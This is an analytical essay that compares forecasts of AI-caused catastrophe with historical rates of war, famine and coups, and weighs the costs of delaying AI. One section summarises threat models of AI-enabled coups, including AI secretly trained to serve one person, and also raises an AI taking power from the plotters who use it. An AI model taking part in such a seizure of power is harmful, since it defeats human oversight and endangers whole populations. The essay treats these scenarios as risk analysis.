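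The superforecasters' low estimates therefore rest partly on an outdated view of the technology. After the tournament, they gave only a 13% chance that by 2070 AI could cheaply replace all human labour or transform society as much (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*). By spring 2026, superforecasters on a later panel gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence before 2100, most likely around 2047 (the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). The definitions differ, but probably not by enough to explain such a large change.

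Correcting that view would raise the superforecasters' estimate but wouldn't close the gap with AI experts. When asked in 2022 to assume that such AI would arrive by 2070, the superforecasters raised their median estimate for human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%. AI experts, making the same assumption, raised theirs from 2% to 6%. Most of the disagreement was about what would happen once the technology existed.

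### Later surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The first estimate is about 170 times the second. Because the institute chose people who disagreed, the estimates show how widely informed opinion ranges, not where most of it lies.

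The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a larger panel in May and June 2026 on the chance that a tenth of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100, both from AI and from any cause. Experts put the chance from AI at 2% if AI progress was slow up to 2030, and 10% if it was rapid. The typical expert attributed about 30% of the total risk to AI in the slow case and 67% in the rapid one.

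The same forecasts give a rough estimate of the risk without AI. If P is the chance of a catastrophe from any cause, then

B = 1 - (1 - P)/(1 - A)

The table applies this to the panel's forecasts and to forecasts by four leading AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute collected the AI forecasts in September for *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

| Forecast for 2100 | AI | Any cause | Implied risk without AI |
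|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 5% | 10% | 5.3% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 10% | 15% | 5.6% |
| AI models | 12.3% | 19% | 7.6% |

Figures calculated from medians are only approximate, but those in the last column hardly change while the estimate for AI more than doubles. The last column's figures are also near the bottom of the 5% to 18% range for social causes over a century, even though they include pandemics. The experts seem to think that war and famine have become less dangerous than the historical record suggests, or that we will be luckier than average this century.

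These experts put the risk from AI below the 12% that AI experts estimated in 2022, even though AI had since advanced faster than almost anyone predicted. The two panels had different members, and the earlier one drew heavily on a movement that worries about AI. The choice of panelists can evidently affect an estimate more than four years of news can.

AI models now forecast ordinary events about as well as the best human forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, cautions that nobody yet knows how much of that skill applies to less traditional questions. The four models' estimates for an AI catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. The models presumably drew on many of the same published forecasts, so their estimates are not independent.

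The way a group combines its answers can also affect how the risks compare. In October 2024, Samotsvety (2024) used geometric means to put the chance of a third world war within ten years at 15% and that of a disaster from AI at 9.7%. The simple averages are 18% for war and 17% for AI. The AI figure rises more because three of the six members who answered on AI gave at least 16%, and one gave 40%.

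### Ord's estimates

In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of existential catastrophe over the following 100 years. This is the best-known comparison by a single author, and Hadshar sets Ord's figures beside the tournament's.

| Cause | Ord, existential catastrophe | Superforecasters, extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.01% |
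| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 0.0018% |
| Natural disasters | 0.01% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause | 17% | 1% |

Ord and the superforecasters give nearly the same estimate of the risk from nuclear war, but Ord's estimate of the risk from AI is 26 times theirs. He considers AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while they consider it five times as dangerous. Hadshar's write-up describes them as agreeing on how the risks compare with one another, but they agree only on how nuclear war compares with natural disasters.

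Some of this difference comes from the definitions. Ord's figures also cover existential catastrophes short of extinction, which add more to his figure for AI than to his figure for nuclear war. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if his estimate for AI were three times too high and his estimate for nuclear war three times too low, the risk from AI would still be about 11 times as large.

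In a 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from climate change had fallen since he wrote the book and that the risk from nuclear war had risen. He thought some changes had lowered the risk from AI, such as more interest in regulation, while others had raised it, such as a faster race between companies.

### The combined estimate

The calculation needs a low and a high value for each risk at each level of severity. A 25-year period runs to about 2050. Most long-range AI forecasts stop at 2100, so they slightly understate the risk over a full century.

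The historical record suggests a 0.6% to 2% chance each year of a social catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity. The low value used here is 0.3%, half the lower figure, because the risk may really have fallen since 1950. For catastrophes that kill 10%, the range is 0.05% to 0.2% a year, including the risk from nuclear weapons. For existential catastrophe, the low value is 0.002% per century and covers only extinction. The high value is 0.5% per century, made up of 0.1% for extinction and 0.4% for permanent collapse or tyranny.

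For AI at the 10% level, the low values are the expert panel's estimates under slow progress, which are 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. The high value for 25 years is Steinhardt's estimate of 10%. The high value for a century is 15%, slightly above the estimates of the AI models and of the AI experts in 2022.

None of these studies gives a figure for AI killing 1% of humanity. If AI disasters varied in size as wars do, those killing more than 1% would be about three times as common as those killing more than 10%. If people either stopped a dangerous system early or failed completely, disasters above the two thresholds would be almost equally common. Doubling the 10% values to estimate the 1% values is a compromise between these two cases.

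The low values for existential catastrophe from AI are 0.03% by 2050, from the superforecasters, and 0.1% over a century, which is close to the sceptical group's 0.12%. The high value is Ord's 10% per century, with half of that risk before 2050. Some people give much higher estimates, and a few give much lower ones.

| Severity | Period | Social causes (B) | AI (A) | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
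| 1% killed | 25 years | 7% to 40% | 2% to 20% | 9% to 52% |
| 1% killed | Century | 26% to 87% | 4% to 30% | 29% to 91% |
| 10% killed | 25 years | 1.2% to 4.9% | 1% to 10% | 2.2% to 14% |
| 10% killed | Century | 5% to 18% | 2% to 15% | 7% to 30% |
| Existential | 25 years | 0.0005% to 0.13% | 0.03% to 5% | 0.03% to 5% |
| Existential | Century | 0.002% to 0.5% | 0.1% to 10% | 0.1% to 10% |

At the 1% level, social causes pose a larger risk than AI on both the low and the high estimates, though combining the lowest estimate for war and famine with the highest for AI could reverse the order. At the existential level, the risk from AI is 20 to 60 times as large as the risk from social causes, and it would be smaller only if a very low estimate for AI were combined with a high one for lasting tyranny.

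At the 10% level, the risks from AI and social causes are close, and which is higher depends on the period. Over 25 years, the low values are about equal, but the high value for AI is twice that for social causes. Over a century, the risk from social causes is slightly higher. War is a state risk, which adds up for as long as the world consists of armed countries. Much of the risk from AI is a transition risk, which people face once, during the move to a world with far more capable machines. If that move happens in the next few decades, the rest of the century adds less to the total risk from AI than to the total risk from war.

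The chance of at least one catastrophe is a poor measure of added risk when that chance is already high. With the high values for a century at the 1% level, AI has a 30% chance of killing that many people, but including it raises the total chance only from 87% to 91%, even though it would add a great many deaths. The expected number of catastrophes, which has no upper limit, would rise from 2 to about 2.4.

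### Weighing a count against an argument

The figures for social causes are based partly on past events, while those for AI rest on forecasts. There are good reasons to discount these forecasts. Estimates by informed people differ by a factor of 170, and the choice of panel or wording can change the result severalfold. Anyone who collects frightening arguments about many new technologies and acts on the most frightening will also tend to pick an exaggerated one.

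The size of the discount depends on how reliable the alternative is. Suppose the record of earlier technologies suggests a risk of 0.1%, arguments about AI suggest 10%, and each figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If we weight them equally, the middle estimate is their geometric mean, 1%. But the average of the possible values is about 3.5%, because the true risk could be far above 1%. The discount would make AI risk negligible only if the arguments were much less reliable than the record.

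The usual reply to the sceptics is that the lack of a record of AI catastrophes is not evidence of safety. In July 1945, atomic bombs had not yet killed anyone. Widely used, highly capable AI is about four years old, and four years without a catastrophe can rule out only a yearly risk above about 53%, at the 95% confidence level used in the rule of three. The reply is correct, but it isn't evidence of danger, because it applies equally to every invention that turned out to be harmless. The case for worry must still rest on what AI systems can do and how well people control them.

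The difference in quality between the social and AI estimates also shrinks as severity rises. At the 1% level, the social estimate comes from real wars and famines. At the 10% level, it depends partly on guesses about nuclear war and the famine after it. For extinction, it depends mostly on a judgement about how hard it would be to kill the last survivors. There are no past existential catastrophes from war or AI to count.

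If all of AI's values were divided by ten, social causes would remain ahead at the 1% level, and AI would remain ahead at the existential level by a factor of two to six. The discount would determine the result only at the 10% level, where it would leave AI well behind social causes over both periods.

### The size of a risk and the value of working on it

A larger risk is not always the better one to work on. The institute asked the tournament's participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, and the time of 100 new researchers, among efforts to prevent different threats. Both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe. The institute also asked them how they would divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on these risks. After the tournament, the superforecasters gave the largest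 share to nuclear weapons and the second largest to AI.

These answers are consistent if people think too little money goes to reducing AI risk. Early projects on a neglected problem usually achieve more than later projects on one that already gets a lot of attention. If every doubling of spending removes a tenth of a risk, another $10 million a year would remove about 0.006 percentage points from a 4% risk on which the world already spends $1 billion a year. The same amount would remove about 0.029 points, nearly five times as much, from a 2% risk on which it spends $100 million a year. That advantage disappears if the smaller risk is five times as hard to reduce.

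Estimates of how hard a risk is to reduce are often the least certain. Williams and colleagues asked about particular measures against nuclear catastrophe. Experts thought that having every nuclear-armed state review its safeguards against accidental launches would lower the risk by 20%, and superforecasters thought 10%. A 20% cut would lower the experts' 5% forecast for 2045 by one percentage point. For AI, the institute has only begun to publish forecasts of what different policies would do, and those come from AI models.

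Other people's efforts can also change quickly. The 2026 panel gave even odds that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. If governments took over most of the work on AI safety, an extra private donation would probably achieve less, even if the risk remained large. A person's best choice may also depend on their training. Someone with 20 years in arms control could well do more good by staying in that field than by starting again in machine learning, whichever danger is greater.

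## How social upheaval and AI change each other's odds

Social and AI risks can each change the other. Rivalry over AI could start a war, for instance, and a government at war might build AI with less care. Treating the two risks as independent makes the arithmetic easier but ignores these effects.

A great power war may add more to existential risk through its effect on AI than through the people it kills. Suppose there is a 20% chance of such a war in the next 25 years, and that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI is 4% without a war and 8% with one. The overall AI risk is then 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 8% = 4.8%, of which war accounts for 0.8 percentage points. That is about six times the highest estimate for social causes acting alone over the same period (0.13%). The doubling is only an assumption, but even if war raised the AI risk by a fifth, it would add 0.16 points, which is still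 above that estimate.

### Rivalry, unemployment and concentrated wealth

Advanced AI could make governments more willing to fight, because the first to have it might gain a lasting advantage. A state that expected to fall permanently behind would have a reason to attack while it still could. Partly for this reason, Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, considers war the greatest danger from people's misuse of AI. He also expects AI to speed up weapons development, and worries that automated systems could misread a rival's actions or undermine nuclear deterrence.

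He acknowledges that his ratings rest on intuition, and the historical precedents are mixed. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 to stop Iraq from getting the bomb, but the United States did not attack the Soviet Union between 1945 and 1949, when only the Americans had nuclear weapons.

If the baseline chance of a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity is 0.1% a year, and rivalry over AI raises it by half, the risk over 25 years grows by about 1.2 percentage points. This increase is slightly larger than the low estimate for all AI catastrophes of that size. Forecasters who estimate deaths caused by AI may not be thinking of wars soldiers fight with ordinary weapons, so their figures could leave out much of this added risk.

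AI could also cause unrest by taking people's jobs. In the industrial revolution, machines mostly replaced manual work, and people could move into jobs that required more thought. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, fears that AI will leave displaced workers with no better jobs to move into. In Turchin's index of political stress, a 20% fall in wages relative to GDP per person raises mass mobilisation by 25%. AI could also leave more graduates competing for fewer good positions, and such competition has the largest effect in Turchin's model.

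Still, unrest rarely leads to mass death. Only about 5% of the past crises in CrisisDB ended in some kind of collapse, and industrial countries eventually responded to unrest with pensions, public schools and unemployment insurance. Carvalho doubts that elites would make such concessions again. Elites used to need the rest of the population as workers and soldiers, but they would no longer need them if machines could do both jobs.

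In his account of how power might become so concentrated, governments competing with foreign rivals exempt AI companies from ordinary rules. The companies then take over much of the economy, including energy and transport, and become part of the security state. They could punish a whole country by cutting off its access to AI.

Carvalho presents this as an unlikely extreme and accepts that the concentration depends on how hard it is for competitors to catch up with the leading companies. The concentration would also take time, and voters could tax the companies or break them up while governments still depended on voters.

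### Seizing power with fewer people

A small group might use AI to seize power without waiting for economic power to build up. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns of three developments. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Someone could secretly train an AI system to serve one person's interests, then let the army or government adopt it. Or a few people could keep the most capable AI to themselves and use it to plan a takeover, hack their opponents or design weapons.

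Coups are common enough to provide a base rate. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) lists illegal and open attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to remove its leader. It counts an attempt as successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days.

| Region | Attempts, 1950–2010 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 169 | 51.5% |
| Americas | 145 | 48.3% |
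| Middle East | 72 | 45.8% |
| Asia | 59 | 55.9% |
| Europe | 12 | 33.3% |
| World | 457 | 49.7% |

This is about 7.5 attempts a year, half of them successful. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers a wider range of events, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts from 1945 to early 2026, or about 11 a year. Coups have become less frequent since the mid-1960s, but they still happen. allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) reports that on 29 August 2026 soldiers fought for several hours in Niger's capital in an apparent attempt to overthrow the military government, which kept power.

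These figures are a poor guide to the danger from AI. Most coups are bloodless, so the frequency of coups does not show how often catastrophes happen. Coups are also concentrated in countries that do not build advanced AI, and neither the United States nor China has had a successful coup since 1950. Powell and Thyne also removed 52 self-coups, which are seizures of power by sitting leaders, from the lists they started with. A leader who already commands the army and buys its AI could be the person best placed to use AI to seize power.

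The reasons coups fail are more informative. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that soldiers mostly try to join the side they expect to win, so plotters need to convince everyone that they have already won. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, explains how this worked against the Soviet plotters of 1991. They had the stronger forces, but Boris Yeltsin's supporters spread the message that troops were deserting the coup. The plotters came to doubt that soldiers would obey them and called off their attack on the parliament.

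Seven of Singh's eight detailed cases come from Ghana, and Orbach thinks Singh gives too little weight to beliefs and to civilians. In Japan in 1936, a rebellion with sympathisers among senior officers collapsed because the emperor, whom the rebels considered divine, ordered the army to crush it. In Turkey in 2016, rebels seized a television station, but the president addressed the country by mobile phone and crowds surrounded the tanks.

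Both accounts agree that a coup needs many people to go along with it. In what GIGA (2025) classifies as a self-coup, South Korean President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to take over key institutions. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) credits lower-ranking soldiers with helping to stop him by disobeying. The Korea Times (2024) reported that some of the soldiers sent to seize the election commission's servers delayed by eating instant noodles. Parliament voted to lift martial law before those soldiers had taken anything.

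AI could remove the need for many people to cooperate in causing a catastrophe. Suppose a plan needs ten commanders to obey, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so. The chance that all ten obey is 0.9^10, or 35%. If copies of one AI system, also 90% likely to obey, replaced the commanders, they would probably all make the same choice, so the chance would be about 90%. But if developers had trained the system to refuse illegal orders, every copy might refuse. The danger depends heavily on who trains the systems and who can check them.

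Using rival AI systems from different developers might help, much as dividing the armed forces can help a ruler. Research by Erica De Bruin, described by Hamilton College, finds that coups are less likely to succeed where a ruler has separate security forces, mainly because some soldiers have a reason to resist. But in Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2021), she warns that this also breeds resentment in the army and makes a coup attempt more likely to become a civil war. Separate forces can also protect a dictator. In a study of 387 attempts, Matthews (2025) finds that plotters are more likely to succeed if they capture the leader, and less likely to capture one who has a separate presidential guard, so a guard of loyal machines could make a dictator very hard to remove.

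A human coup could also end in a takeover by AI. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI with great power when they could not easily use people to supervise it. If the system then handed power back to them, that would be some evidence that people could control it, but they would get this evidence only after taking the risk.

### One decisive disaster or many smaller harms

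The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. On the decisive view, one extremely capable system causes a sudden disaster, for example by taking the resources people need to live. On the accumulative view, many AI systems cause smaller harms, which add up until society can no longer recover from a shock it would once have survived.

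Her example is set in 2040. AI has flooded public debate with fake material, and people no longer know which sources to trust. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then a cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. Governments are too busy with crises at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

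In this story, the last stage looks like a social catastrophe, even though AI helped cause it. An observer might blame the deaths on the war alone. Comparing the total risk with and without AI avoids this problem in principle, but nobody can observe the world without AI.

The power law for wars gives a rough idea of how much lost resilience could matter. If shocks follow the same kind of curve, with a tail exponent of 0.5, then halving the size of the smallest shock that would break society makes society-breaking shocks 1.4 times as common (2^0.5). Cutting it to a tenth makes them 3.2 times as common. With an exponent of 2, they would be 4 times and 100 times as common. Weaker institutions therefore raise the risk in every case, but how much depends on the kind of shock.

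Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societies have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more connected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can spread. But the pandemic also showed that a connected world can absorb a severe shock, since food supplies, power and government kept working in most countries. Her example explains how a collapse could spread worldwide, but not why it would be permanent. Martin similarly rates scenarios in which AI gradually weakens society as more plausible than an AI-driven war, but less likely to lead to existential catastrophe.

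Another objection is that so many interacting harms are impossible to predict. Kasirzadeh answers that this is a reason to monitor them, as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole banking system. She does not say what level of damage would be critical, and until somebody does, it will be hard to tell whether society is approaching it. Her distinction is still useful for policy, because strict control of the most capable AI systems could prevent a decisive disaster but would do little about the harm from thousands of ordinary systems.

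### How war and breakdown affect the care taken with AI

A dangerous project that begins out of fear of an enemy can continue after the reason for the fear has gone. Many scientists joined the American atomic bomb project because they feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944, the Allies knew that Germany was nowhere near having one. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the project on grounds of conscience, and the work did not slow down. Similar fears would give governments that see AI as decisive in a war reasons to skip tests and keep failures secret. Secrecy would make it harder for outside researchers to find mistakes.

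But war could also delay advanced AI. Factories in Taiwan make most of the world's leading chips, and a Chinese invasion would probably interrupt the supply. The nuclear experts surveyed in 2024 gave an invasion a 25% chance by 2030. Whether the delay improved safety would depend on how people used the extra time. A government at war might also bring competing AI companies under one command, which could make them less likely to rush to beat each other but intensify the race with the enemy.

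Another danger of state breakdown is theft, because people stop guarding what they used to guard. After the Soviet Union broke up, thieves stole nuclear material from poorly protected sites. In 1994, police in Prague seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. An AI model would be easier to steal in one respect, since a thief can copy it and leave the original in place. Running a large model still takes expensive computers and reliable power, which would be scarce in a collapsing country but easy to find abroad.

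None of these effects has been measured well. War seems more likely to reduce care in AI development than to increase it, at least if the countries leading in AI are fighting each other and can still get chips.

### Could AI make old catastrophes rarer?

AI might reduce the baseline risk by making people richer. *Economic Shocks and Civil Conflict* (Miguel, Satyanath and Sergenti, 2004) studied 41 African countries and used changes in rainfall to separate the effect of growth on war from the effect of war on growth. It found that a five-percentage-point drop in growth raised the chance of civil conflict the following year by about half. This is better evidence than a simple comparison of rich and poor countries, but it comes from economies that relied on farming and is weak evidence about wars between great powers. Growth also might not reduce conflict at all if most of the gains went to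 the owners of AI.

There is direct evidence, on a small scale, that AI could help in a famine. Aiken and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, tested a system in Togo that used phone records to find the poorest people. It missed 4–21% fewer of them than the government's options for targeting aid by region. Better targeting could save lives because in many famines there was enough food, but it did not reach the people who starved. It would not have saved many people in China in 1960, because the government was taking the grain.

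Better forecasting has the same limit. Earlier warnings from AI models could give diplomats and aid workers more time, but leaders still have to act on them. The United Nations Security Council demanded an end to the siege of El Fasher in June 2024, more than a year before the massacre there.

Medicine could help most at the 10% level, because both events known to have quickly come near or passed that level were epidemics. The same knowledge can help an attacker. Kasirzadeh cites a 2022 study by a drug company that examined whether its drug-discovery methods could produce compounds similar to the nerve agent VX.

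Experts do not seem to expect AI progress to greatly reduce other risks overall. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the implied risk from everything except AI was no lower if AI progress was rapid. It should have been lower if the experts thought faster progress would protect people from war and disease. They may have expected the benefits and the new dangers to cancel out.

### What a delay would cost

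Any protection that AI offers is a reason to build it sooner. The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks, which accumulate over time, from transition risks, which come from making a change and which he called "step risks" in *Superintelligence* (2014). War is a state risk, so delaying AI's protection prolongs exposure to it. The move to advanced AI is largely a transition risk, so a delay adds little to it and could reduce it if people use the time to prepare.

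Let b be the yearly baseline risk and f the share of it that advanced AI would remove. A delay of t years then adds about f × b × t to the risk. If the delay also cuts the AI risk by an amount c, the two effects balance when

t = c / (f × b)

The table shows the length of delay that would cancel out a one-point cut in AI risk, assuming that AI would remove the whole baseline risk (f = 1). This assumption is the most favourable to haste.

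| Severity | Baseline per year, low to high | Years, low baseline | Years, high baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of humanity killed | 0.05% to 0.2% | 20 | 5 |
| Existential catastrophe | 0.00002% to 0.005% | 50,000 | 200 |

If AI would remove only half of the baseline, every figure in the last two columns doubles. A ten-year delay would be worthwhile to someone concerned mainly with existential catastrophe even if it cut the AI risk by only 0.05 points. To be worthwhile to someone concerned with the deaths of hundreds of millions, it would have to cut the AI risk by 0.5 to 2 points, so the choice is much closer.

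Other technologies would keep advancing during a delay, which makes delay riskier. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pathogens at 3.3% per century. If advanced AI would remove that risk as well as the high baseline, the 200 years in the table would fall to about 26. But AI could also help people make such pathogens, in which case a delay might reduce that risk.

A delay might also fail to make AI safer. If only the most careful developers stopped, others could catch up. Chips could accumulate during a pause and allow a sudden jump in capability afterwards. And some of the danger from AI is a state risk, since the accumulating harms Kasirzadeh describes would continue as long as people used poorly controlled systems.

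### The case for moving faster

Leopold Aschenbrenner and the economist Philip Trammell (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster technological progress usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens. In their model, progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. Richer people also gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they give up more consumption for safety.

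The strongest reply is that the result depends on society choosing its safety policies well. Competing companies and governments may not, because each gains from being first while everyone shares the danger. Faster progress can also add to the risk directly if safety research takes a fixed number of years however quickly AI improves. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that their conclusion can fail under these conditions, which people who favour delay expect.

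Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead asks what would be best for people already alive. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of humanity. If AI could prevent nearly all of those deaths, cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would justify only about 16 months of delay. He compares building such AI to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. In many versions of his model, the best course is to develop highly capable AI quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully.

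This delay is far shorter than the 200 years in the table because the estimate counts deaths from disease and old age, and gives no weight to people not yet born. Anyone who cares much about future generations should accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from ever living. The argument also depends on AI curing ageing soon after it arrives. If AI prevented only a tenth of deaths, the delay worth accepting would rise to about 13 years.

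In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen questions whether delaying AI would preserve the calm that people in rich countries have grown used to. He argues that this period is unusual, with American power keeping the peace and little radical change in technology, and that upheaval is the historical norm and would return even without AI. He also argues that nobody living at the time could have predicted the effects of the printing press, so detailed arguments that AI will cause extinction deserve little trust. He adds that China might go ahead with AI if the United States held back.

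The record of wars and famines suggests about a 1% chance each year of a social catastrophe that kills 1% of humanity, which makes one more likely than not within a century. Luck may explain much of the calm since 1945. But the same record suggests a very low risk of extinction, because history's normal upheavals left survivors to rebuild even when they killed millions, which might not be true of the worst outcomes from AI.

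Scott Alexander argues in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* (2023), his reply to Cowen, that being unable to predict what AI will do is no reason to be confident that it will be safe. Cowen could answer that nobody can predict the effects of a delay either, and that a delay might give the lead to a less careful government. That is a reason to doubt a pause by one country alone, but it is a much weaker objection to a pause that the leading countries could agree on and verify.
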